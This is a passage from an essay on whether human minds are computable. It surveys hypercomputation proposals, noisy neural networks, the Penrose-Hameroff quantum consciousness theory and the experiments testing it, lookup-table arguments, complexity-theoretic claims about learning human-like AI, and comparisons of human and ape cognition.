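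The terms "gapped" and "gapless" describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. A computer can calculate the energies of any finite sample to any desired accuracy, because they come from a finite table of numbers. But a sample can look gapless until it reaches a certain size and then become gapped, and no program can calculate that size in general. Copeland and Shagrir take this as a possible counterexample to their super-bold thesis. The argument about minds doesn't need that thesis, and a brain doesn't grow without limit. Cubitt and colleagues also admit that their material is highly artificial.

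*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) proves a similar result for an infinite chain of atoms. A program can calculate better and better upper limits on the gap in the interior of the chain, but no program can always determine whether the gap is greater than zero.

*Computability in Quantum Mechanics* describes results of this kind as routine for any system that can contain a Turing machine, including a set of colliding billiard balls. It notes that the state of such a system at any given time is still computable.

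In "Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything" (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino argued that a complete theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system, from which algorithms derive physical facts. Gödel's theorem and related results imply that such a system cannot prove some truths. They concluded that only "non-algorithmic understanding" could reach these truths. Since a simulation is algorithmic, they inferred that the universe cannot be one.

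The Game of Life is a counterexample to the last step, because a laptop can run it without being able to decide which patterns will eventually die out. Likewise, a simulation of the universe would need the laws that lead from one state to the next, but it wouldn't need to prove every truth about its future. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and his co-authors would have to show that what happens at some particular time and place is uncomputable.

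### Computers near black holes

An accelerating Turing machine has to take its steps faster and faster, but general relativity might allow a computer to run at an ordinary speed and still finish infinitely many steps, because clocks on different paths through spacetime can record different amounts of time. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky illustrated the idea in 1987, before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem. In his example, a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true flies off in a satellite, while on Earth his students, then their students, and so on, check one case after another. If the satellite's acceleration is extreme enough, infinitely many generations could work on the problem during a finite part of his life.

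Some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, also have this property. A computer in such a spacetime could run a program for an unlimited time and send a signal if the program halted. An observer who had received no signal after a certain time on her own watch, perhaps an hour, would know that the program never halts. The standard mathematical description of a rotating black hole includes a spacetime of this kind. The mathematician István Németi and his colleagues have suggested that people might one day build such a computer.

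There are practical difficulties. John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that the signals could reach the observer with enough energy to destroy her. The computer might also need unlimited memory, and so unlimited matter.

Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent an infinite speed-up in general. In one of their examples, the computer's surroundings have a low, constant temperature. A particle energetic enough to destroy the computer is very unlikely to hit it in any finite period, but such a collision is practically certain over an infinite one.

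Similarly, a black hole slowly evaporates unless something keeps feeding it. If surrounding radiation feeds it, that radiation will eventually destroy the computer. The observer also has to reach an inner boundary of the black hole, where Borsten and Kim expect her to burn up.

In the simplest case, without gravity, they find that an observer can gain time on a computer by accelerating. But acceleration makes empty space look hot to her. If she can survive a temperature T for a time τ, the computer's time exceeds hers by a factor α, where

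ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature the right-hand side is about 10¹⁴ per second, so the limit on α after one second is *e* raised to the power of about 10¹⁴. This speed-up would be enormous but finite, and solving the halting problem this way requires an infinite one.

Borsten and Kim rely partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, so they haven't shown conclusively that no spacetime could support a hypercomputer. This hardly matters for brains, because gravity's effect on time varies so little across a head. Gravity is weaker at the top of a standing person's head than at the chin, so time passes slightly faster at the top. If the two are 20 centimetres apart, the difference over 80 years is about 55 billionths of a second.

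### Weights with infinitely many digits

Neural networks look more relevant to brains than black holes do. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks of simple units that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number called a weight. These networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if the weights are fractions, and more if the weights can be any real numbers. Müller cites this work to support his view that analogue mechanisms could compute things that Turing machines can't.

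The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. Suppose a weight is 0.1011… in binary, where the *n*th digit is 1 if program number *n* halts and 0 otherwise. Doubling the number gives 1.011…, and the 1 before the point shows the first program halts. The network removes that 1 and doubles the rest to get 0.11…, which shows the second program never halts. It can look up the answer for any program by repeating these steps.

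The logician Martin Davis objected that it is no surprise to get uncomputable results out of a device with uncomputable numbers in it. Someone would also have to explain how a brain acquired an uncomputable weight. Evolution could favour brains whose weights had useful early digits, but the millionth digit would make no difference to an animal's survival.

Doubling also doubles any error. If the stored value is wrong by one part in a thousand, then after ten doublings the error is as large as the signal. Reading the hundredth digit would require the original value to be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰.

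Neurons are nowhere near this accurate. In a neuron with a realistic membrane capacitance of 100 picofarads and a voltage range of 100 millivolts, moving one ion with a single unit of charge across the membrane changes the voltage by about 1.6 billionths of a volt. The range therefore contains only about 60 million such steps, enough to encode about 26 binary digits. Random movements of ions would make most of those digits unreadable.

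Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that realistic noise takes away the networks' extra power. They considered networks that read a string of symbols and have to give the right yes-or-no answer with a fixed margin of reliability, however long the string is. With noise, such a network can do no more than a finite automaton, which has no tape. Maass and Sontag showed in 1999 that with common kinds of noise, including noise that follows a bell curve, the network can do even less and can reliably answer only questions that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols. For example, it can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of 1s.

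These theorems show that a network needs protection from noise, as well as continuous quantities, to beat a Turing machine, and neurons do not have that protection. The theorems don't show that noise limits people this much in everyday life. A laptop is subject to noise too, and over an infinite time it would also lose track of the count.

Noise also makes the network easier to simulate. As with the noisy neuron near its firing threshold, a simulation can usually round off the weights and still get the probabilities nearly right.

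### Coin tosses

Noise might seem to create a different problem if it is genuinely random, because no program can reproduce a random process exactly. Church showed in 1940 that any infinite, genuinely random sequence of 0s and 1s is uncomputable. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that their bold thesis is false if the universe allows both unlimited memory and genuine randomness. Copeland thinks that a digital computer attached to a random source could compute something no Turing machine can, but Shagrir denies that the computer would be *computing* the random sequence.

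On the output reading, a program only has to reproduce the right probabilities, and fair coin tosses are enough for that. Suppose a neuron has a three in ten chance of firing. The program tosses a coin four times, which gives one of sixteen equally likely results, numbered 0 to 15. It fires on 0, 1 or 2, does nothing on 3 to 9, and repeats the four tosses on 10 or more. Over many trials, no statistical test could distinguish the program from the neuron. An ordinary Turing machine has no coin, but it can calculate the probability of firing.

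Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in 1956 that a machine that can toss a fair coin computes no function that an ordinary Turing machine can't. If a machine with a coin gives the right answer to each question at least two times in three, an ordinary Turing machine can find that answer by working through every possible sequence of tosses, first of length one, then two, and so on. It keeps track of the total probability of the sequences that lead to each answer, and stops when one answer's total passes a half. That answer must be right, because the wrong answers together have a probability of at most a third.

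They also found an exception. If the coin's probability of landing heads is itself an uncomputable number, the machine can estimate its digits by tossing the coin many times, and those digits might encode answers to the halting problem. But this method is very slow. For a nearly fair coin, it takes about 250,000 tosses to estimate the probability to within roughly 0.001, and a hundred times as many for each further decimal place. At a thousand tosses a second, an estimate to within one part in a million would take about eight years. The probability would also have to stay exactly the same throughout, which is unlikely in a neuron because neurons constantly change.

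Chance therefore helps a sceptic only if it conceals something that isn't really chance. Penrose believes that it does.

### The Penrose-Hameroff proposal

Penrose concluded from his Gödel argument that the brain uses uncomputable physics. He looked for this physics in the collapse of quantum states. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there, but a measurement always finds it in one place. In standard quantum mechanics, each result has a probability, and nothing determines which one occurs.

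Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse without any measurement. An object in a superposition of two positions would bend spacetime in two different ways at once, and he thinks this is unstable. The superposition should last for a time of about

τ = ħ/E

where E is a measure of how different the two gravitational fields are. Heavier objects and wider separations give a larger E and so a faster collapse. Penrose also suggested that the result of the collapse is neither random nor computable.

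The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes that give cells their shape and transport materials inside them. In orchestrated objective reduction, the theory he and Penrose developed in the 1990s, the proteins in many microtubules enter a shared superposition, whose collapse produces a moment of consciousness and influences which neurons fire.

Penrose and Hameroff often use an example in which collapse happens forty times a second, so each superposition lasts 25 milliseconds. The formula then gives an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, roughly a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. The superposition has to survive the thermal motion around it long enough to collapse by itself.

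### How long a superposition could last

When the surroundings disturb a superposition, it soon behaves like an ordinary mixture of possibilities, a process called decoherence. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated how quickly collisions with ions and water molecules, and the electrical pull of more distant ions, would cause decoherence in the brain. He found times between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neurons work on much longer timescales, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, so he concluded that thinking does not rely on superpositions.

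Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had imagined an electrical disturbance in two places at once, about 24 nanometres apart along a microtubule. In their theory, each protein is in a superposition of two shapes whose atomic nuclei differ in position by no more than the width of a nucleus. A superposition with a smaller separation takes longer to decohere. They also objected that Tegmark's formula gives longer decoherence times at higher temperatures, whereas heat normally destroys superpositions.

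| Estimate | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark, a neuron both firing and not firing | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Tegmark, a microtubule | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and co-authors, corrected for the differences between the models | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and co-authors, with added shielding | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Processes in neurons | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |

Tegmark's figure for microtubules depends on his model, and Hagan and his co-authors were right to question it. But even their corrected figure is at least 250 times too short for the 25-millisecond example. Closing that gap depends on the suggestion that charged particles and ordered water around the microtubules shield them from disturbance. Nobody has measured a superposition of the kind they describe in a living neuron, let alone one that lasts for milliseconds.

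### Looking for gravitational collapse

Physicists have also tested the idea that gravity causes collapse. In Lajos Diósi's version of the theory, each collapse gives particles a slight random push. Charged particles emit radiation when pushed, so ordinary matter should constantly give off faint X-rays and gamma rays.

Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays. In 2021 they reported finding no significant excess over the background they expected from ordinary radioactivity.

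The theory predicts more radiation when it spreads out the mass of each particle less. Penrose had suggested using the spread of the particle's quantum state, which for a nucleus in the germanium crystal is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The experiment showed that the spread must be at least about ten times larger, which rules out the simplest version of the theory. In 2022 several of the same physicists applied the limit to microtubules and judged orchestrated objective reduction highly implausible if it relies on this kind of collapse.

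Penrose can reply that his own proposal doesn't include Diósi's random pushes and need not produce any radiation. The experiment doesn't refute that version. But Penrose has never given a complete account of how the collapse takes place, so his version is harder to test.

### Experiments on microtubules

Michael Wiest and Arjan Singh Puniani argued in 2025 that experiments on microtubules support the theory. Some of these experiments involve light. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported that when they used ultraviolet light to excite tryptophan, an amino acid in the tubes, the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres, which was further than they expected from the standard theory of energy transfer. Two anaesthetics shortened the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported evidence that microtubules show superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together.

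But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one of the tube's protein building blocks. An excited tryptophan also usually loses its energy within a few billionths of a second, millions of times sooner than the theory's 25 milliseconds.

In another experiment, published in 2024, Wiest and his colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before exposing them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The rats given the drug took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. This suggests that isoflurane may act partly through microtubules. It is much weaker evidence of quantum effects, because microtubules also have ordinary functions in neurons, such as transporting materials, and either drug could interfere with those.

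If future experiments find long-lasting superpositions in microtubules, the brain might be a kind of quantum computer, and simulating it could take far more computation. But Turing machines can simulate quantum computers, and Baez's result covers quantum particles, so evidence that the brain uses quantum physics is not evidence that its physics is uncomputable. Even proof that gravity causes collapse wouldn't show that, since collapse in Diósi's version has random results with computable probabilities.

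Penrose's theory requires the results of collapse to follow an uncomputable rule, which would be very hard to detect. Some program could print any finite record of results, and chance could also produce it. Better evidence would be a person or a piece of brain tissue that reliably and correctly answered a wide range of halting questions for which no known method works, with mathematicians confirming the answers later. None of the microtubule experiments tested for anything like this.

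## Finite brains, lookup tables and the cost of computing

Someone who correctly answered halting questions all day for eighty years would still answer only finitely many. Some ordinary program prints the same answers, because a program can contain a list of them. So on the output reading, even this person's mind is computable, although it looked like a clear example of one that isn't.

### Why a finite function is always computable

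A program for a function with finitely many inputs can be a table that lists each input beside its value, which the machine searches for the input it is given. The function is computable even if nobody knows the values, as with the function that depended on the Riemann hypothesis. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions about halting. Each list has a program that prints it, so some program prints the correct list. The halting problem is uncomputable only because it covers infinitely many programs. Likewise, the creature that nods at programs that halt can outdo every Turing machine only if it can respond to programs of any length.

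A human life contains finitely many distinguishable inputs. Even if the senses deliver ten billion bits a second, they take in only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ bits in eighty years. The number of possible input histories is therefore enormous but finite, and a table could pair each history with a response. If chance affects the responses, the table would list their probabilities instead. An exact probability might be an uncomputable number, but rounding it to twenty decimal places would make no difference that anyone could detect in a lifetime.

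The output reading is therefore true, given only the weak assumption that the senses can't distinguish infinitely many inputs. The argument uses no premise about neurons, and we learn very little about people from its conclusion.

### How many states can a brain have?

Physics offers a more general reason to think that brains are finite. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information a region of space can contain. For a sphere of radius R that contains total energy E, the limit is

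number of bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The energy includes the energy equivalent of the mass, mc². For a brain with a mass of 1.5 kg and a radius of 6.7 cm, the limit is

2π × 0.067 × 1.5 × (3.00 × 10⁸) / (1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits

The brain therefore has at most 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴² distinguishable states. Borsten and Kim treat the Bekenstein bound as a limit on memory, analogous to their own limit on how much relativity can speed up a computer.

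The calculation assumes that a sphere of this size encloses the brain. Brains are longer than they are wide, so the sphere should be slightly bigger, but this hardly changes the result. Bekenstein's original argument, which was heuristic, was that dropping a box into a black hole could violate the second law of thermodynamics if the box contained more information than this. In 2008, Horacio Casini proved a carefully defined version of the bound within quantum field theory. The bound also counts every possible arrangement of that much energy in that much space, and almost none of them is a living brain.

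The bound limits only the number of distinguishable states. A quantum bit, for example, has two states that a measurement can reliably distinguish, but it can also be in infinitely many combinations of them, which the bound does not limit. The bound still provides some of the evidence that Webb lacked when he assumed that a person has finitely many internal states.

### Block's conversation machine

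A lookup table of every possible 1,000-character conversation, roughly a minute of speech, would have 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, entries, using only 26 letters and a space. A table for 56-character conversations would already have about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰.

Even a question as short as "What is the capital of Australia" has 32 characters, and there are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ strings of that length. That is more than the number of bits a brain could store according to the Bekenstein bound. So when the woman hears the question, she isn't consulting a table with a separate entry for every string that long.

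In 1981 Ned Block used such a table to criticise the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Block imagined that programmers had listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the next, and so on. The machine would pass the test, but it only matches strings. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not just on the behaviour itself.

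Critics have replied that programmers might make the table by running a computer model of a mind on every possible conversation and storing the results. They argue that if the model was intelligent, the table might be a faster version of the same program, and so intelligent too. This argument isn't very convincing, because the model would have done all the thinking before the judge's conversation began.

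In Chandaria and colleagues' terms, Block's machine matches a person at the behavioural but not the computational level. It satisfies the output reading for an hour of typed conversation. The sufficiency reading requires the *right* computation, and people presumably don't converse by looking up whole conversations, so the machine isn't a counterexample to that reading.

### Would idealising people help?

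The Church-Turing thesis avoids triviality by ignoring limits on the clerk's time and paper. One could try to keep the output reading from being trivial in a similar way, but whether this works depends largely on which limits one ignores.

Even if the woman lived forever, she would have only finitely many distinguishable states if her brain stayed the same size. If her next state depends only on her present state and her input, a finite table of rules covers her responses to histories of any length. As Borsten and Kim note, a computer with finite memory is only a finite automaton, even if it can run indefinitely.

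Giving her unlimited paper makes her more powerful, because she can carry out any program by hand. But a finite set of states with unlimited paper is a Turing machine. On the same assumptions, a Turing machine could compute anything she could, even if she had flashes of insight along the way.

The claim becomes substantive if her brain can also grow without limit, because a finite table of rules might then not cover its behavior. But what she would eventually say depends on how her brain grows. Her responses would be computable under one imagined pattern of growth but not under another, and facts about actual people don't determine which pattern is right.

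The simulation reading keeps a little more content without any idealisation. It requires a single program that can reach any desired accuracy, so there are infinitely many questions to answer about even one second of one brain. No program could print all the digits of an uncomputable voltage, but the digits lost in noise would make no difference, as with the neural networks' weights.

### What can be computed in a reasonable time

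Asking how large and how slow the program would have to be gives the claim more content, and Aaronson (2011) recommends this approach in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He assumes, generously, that no one would need an exchange longer than 10²⁰ bits to judge someone else conscious. A lookup table could cover every exchange of that length, so he concludes that computability theory cannot rule out a computer passing the Turing test.

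Penrose had already considered such tables in *Shadows of the Mind*. He answered that a table of mathematical statements would be correct only by an absurdly unlikely accident, and that his argument was about how people decide which statements are true. Aaronson objects that Penrose started with a task that people can do and computers can't, but has retreated to a claim about what happens inside the computer.

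Complexity theory studies how the cost of solving a problem grows with its size, *n*. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. They call a problem *tractable* if it has an efficient algorithm. At a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

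| Size of problem | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

The definition has odd consequences, since an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, but it works well for most problems that come up in practice.

In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A program can decide this by checking every string of that length or less, but for a thousand symbols this would take far longer than the stars will last. Gödel pointed out that if there were a fast method, machines could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions, even though the *Entscheidungsproblem* is unsolvable.

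His question is now part of the P versus NP problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP contains those for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. Most experts think that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

Aaronson suggests that Penrose could instead have conjectured that the computation needed to pass the Turing test grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No program would then be much more efficient than the giant lookup table. People would still be computable, but no computer in the observable universe could imitate a person for long.

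This conjecture has real content, but there is little reason to believe it. Problems that complexity theorists consider intractable, such as factoring very large numbers, seem at least as hard for people as for computers. People might be unusually good at something else, such as noticing patterns, but someone would have to explain why no efficient program could do the same. Proving the conjecture also looks hopeless for now, since mathematicians can't even prove that P and NP differ.

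### The cost of simulating quantum physics

Quantum mechanics gives a more concrete reason why a brain might take a lot of computing to simulate. The most direct method stores every amplitude, and the number of amplitudes doubles with each added quantum bit. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 quantum bits need about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Fifty need about 18 million gigabytes, and a hundred need about 2 × 10²² gigabytes. Other methods use less memory but take more time, and every known method that works for all quantum systems needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

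Borsten and Kim report that researchers widely believe an efficiency version of the Church-Turing thesis is false, because quantum computers are probably much faster than classical computers at some tasks. This doesn't affect the simulation reading, which ignores how much time or memory a computation takes.

These computing demands may also be avoidable. A quantum computer wouldn't need to store all the amplitudes. And if superpositions in the brain disappear as quickly as most estimates suggest, a program could probably treat an ion channel as a noisy switch and ignore nearly all the quantum detail. Existing simulations of brain tissue use approximations like this. But nobody has proved that such a simulation would preserve everything that matters for thought.

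### Tractable cognition

The resources that computing requires also limit which explanations of thinking are plausible. According to the *tractable cognition thesis*, people's mental abilities must be tractable, because their brains are finite and they often have to respond within seconds. A theory is wrong if it implies that people routinely solve a problem that would take a brain longer than the age of the universe.

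In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that tractable problems should include more than those an algorithm can solve in at most a fixed power of the input's size. Some problems are hard in general but easy when one part of them is small. Suppose a host has invited a thousand guests, some of whom have quarrelled, and wants to disinvite at most ten so that no two enemies attend. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten guests. But one person from each remaining quarrel has to go, so the host can pick a quarrel, try removing each of the two people in turn, and repeat this at most ten times. That leaves at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to consider. People might solve such problems quickly because the difficult part is usually small in everyday life.

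*Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) argues that complexity may also limit attempts to connect brain measurements with behaviour, and that reduction might then be impossible. This would be a problem for explanatory reductionism, but a mapping can be computable even if working it out takes more computation than scientists can do.

### Van Rooij's theorem about learning

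Even if an efficient program for a human mind exists, it might be very hard to find. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that this search could require an exponential amount of computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove something similar about machine learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Their theorem therefore concerns whether people can build minds by machine learning, and it can't show that minds are uncomputable.

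Dr Ingenia's task is to find a program A, no longer than some given limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a randomly chosen situation, B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of choosing a suitable behaviour at random. The program has to beat this by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as the situations become more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 5 out of 100 behaviours are suitable, a program that succeeds 6% of the time might be good enough. Her method also doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

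This is a very low standard, and yet van Rooij and colleagues claim that no efficient method can meet it. The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be at least as hard as every problem in NP. Someone supplies random strings labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which. The proof then goes roughly like this:

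1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings.
4. If a perfect short program exists, the method will sometimes produce a program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, it never will. Repeating the procedure enough times therefore reveals which case it is.
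5. So her method would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, and every problem in NP along with it. Almost nobody believes that this is possible.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" for human minds.

### Is human behaviour as hard as the worst case?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. Dr Ingenia only needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data that an efficient program could generate. The proof shows that every efficient method fails on some data, but not that human behaviour is data of that kind.

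Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to recognising images. Yet neural networks have learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and learning to sort pictures into light and dark is easier still. These tasks are possible because real images are highly structured. Human behaviour has structure too, since chess players mostly make legal moves and speakers mostly use grammatical sentences. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others.

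This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about people. The earlier point about tables raises a more general difficulty. For any single target, some learning method succeeds trivially by ignoring the data and printing the right program. Van Rooij and her colleagues grant that there is a right program for human behaviour, so if it is within the length limit, such a method exists for people too. Finding that method might be as hard as building the mind in any other way, but a proof of difficulty has to cover a range of possible targets, and someone then has to justify that range.

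One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ciphers designed to be unpredictable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pencil and paper for this, and that learning their behaviour may be easier if the data include their written working. If the data leave out a secret key, no method can predict the coded message, but that is hardly an interesting limit on artificial intelligence. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

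Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If people are physical, some physical process has already produced creatures that use language. Anyone who thinks producing them is intractable has to accept either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a reasonable challenge to physicalists who think that producing intelligence takes too much computation. It doesn't directly contradict van Rooij and her colleagues, because evolution didn't have to learn from examples of human behaviour. Evolution also had about four billion years, and Aaronson thinks complexity theory is nowhere near being able to calculate whether that is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve.

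## What the chimpanzee-human comparison shows

For more than 99.8% of those four billion years, humans and chimpanzees had the same ancestors. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Yet of the two species, only humans prove theorems.

People have drawn different conclusions from this. Some argue that human brains are too much like chimpanzee brains to contain a special uncomputable ingredient. Deutsch infers that whatever makes people intelligent must be a fairly small amount of information, which a program could contain. Others expect machines to surpass people as people have surpassed chimpanzees. A finite table already makes the output reading true of both people and apes, so the comparison matters mainly for the simulation and explanatory readings.

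### The same tissue, and more of it

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's has about 28 billion. The human figure comes from a 2009 study in which Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues dissolved the brains of four men and counted the cell nuclei in samples of the fluid. The chimpanzee figure is an estimate from brain size. In primates, the number of neurons rises steadily with brain size, and humans have roughly the number expected for a primate with a brain as big as ours.

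Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, report that most regions of the cortex are larger in people than in other primates. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, seems mostly to have grown, though researchers once thought it was different in kind. A review, *The prefrontal cortex*, finds that this region's functions form a continuum across people and other primates, although its frontmost part has developed greatly in people.

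People and chimpanzees share less of their DNA than the familiar figure of nearly 99%, which is based only on single-letter differences in stretches that line up. Yoo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost completely and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome doesn't line up with another's in a simple way. Much of this is repetitive DNA. They also list human-only genes that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. One of them, *NOTCH2NL*, seems to let the cells that produce neurons multiply for longer.

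None of this suggests that human brains contain a new kind of material. A small change in quantity can still make a dramatic difference. In 1950, Turing gave the example of an atomic pile. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a slightly larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that a few human minds are like the larger pile, because one idea leads them to many more, and that animals' minds are "very definitely sub-critical". Both piles contain the same materials, and the same computable equations describe them.

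The similarity between human and chimpanzee brains makes it unlikely that people have an uncomputable ingredient that chimpanzees lack. But it doesn't follow that human minds are computable, because nobody has shown that chimpanzee minds are. If someone proved that human brains do something uncomputable, the same similarity would be a reason to suspect that chimpanzee brains do too.

### What toddlers and apes can do

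In the best-known direct comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. There were ten physical tasks and six social ones, according to *The lemur baseline*, which used the same tests on lemurs. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools. The social ones included following a pointing finger and learning a solution from a demonstration.

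The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans got about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape scored between 33% and 36%. In one social task, a person showed how to get a reward out of a tube. According to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), the children copied the demonstration, but the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

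According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, children have special social skills from an early age, which let them learn what other people know. Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills* reports the conclusion that the difference between humans and chimpanzees isn't simply that bigger brains make people cleverer at everything.

This conclusion is open to two objections. The demonstrators were human, so the children learned from their own species and the apes did not. Cantlon and Piantadosi also point out that learning by watching is harder than learning alone, because the learner must keep up with someone else. An animal that takes in information slowly would do badly at it even without a specifically social weakness.

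The study compared toddlers with much older chimpanzees, whose average age was ten according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. It therefore provides little evidence about adult reasoning. But it suggests that children don't start out with a general advantage in dealing with objects and quantities, and that much of the mathematical ability they later develop depends on what they learn from others.

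### More capacity or a new kind of process?

Cantlon and Piantadosi think people differ from other primates mainly in *information capacity*, the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They predict that other species will have some success at nearly everything people do, but will fail as tasks become longer or more complicated. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only human children learned all three. Chimpanzees use about twenty kinds of tool, yet animals in the wild rarely use one tool to make another.

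More of the same capacity can produce a new ability. *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of an animal that can remember only three items. It can't recognise the pattern ABAB, which is four items long, but it could if it remembered one more item.

People reach a similar limit a little later. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which is grammatical but almost impossible to follow by ear. Anyone with pencil and paper can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed.

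Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. Many animals notice that things look alike, but on this view only people reason about relations that don't depend on appearance, such as the relation between a dog and a doghouse, which is also the relation between a bird and a birdhouse. Animals can learn to tell a display of identical pictures from one of different pictures, but Penn and his co-authors suggested that the animals may just notice how varied the display looks. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that crows and their relatives can match pairs by relation, and that chimpanzees can make harder comparisons once they have learned symbols for "same" and "different".

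Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed in 2022 that only people have internal languages in which they combine symbols into mental programs. For a square, the program might be "draw a line and turn through a right angle, four times". Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which people and baboons had to find the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. People, including young children and those with little schooling, found this much easier with squares and other regular shapes. The baboons did no better with regular shapes than with irregular ones.

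That result is hard for the capacity theory to explain, because a square has as many sides as the irregular shapes. Cantlon and Piantadosi say it is unclear whether other species lack the right algorithms or just the memory to use them. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, seem right to say that what makes human thought unique "remains poorly understood".

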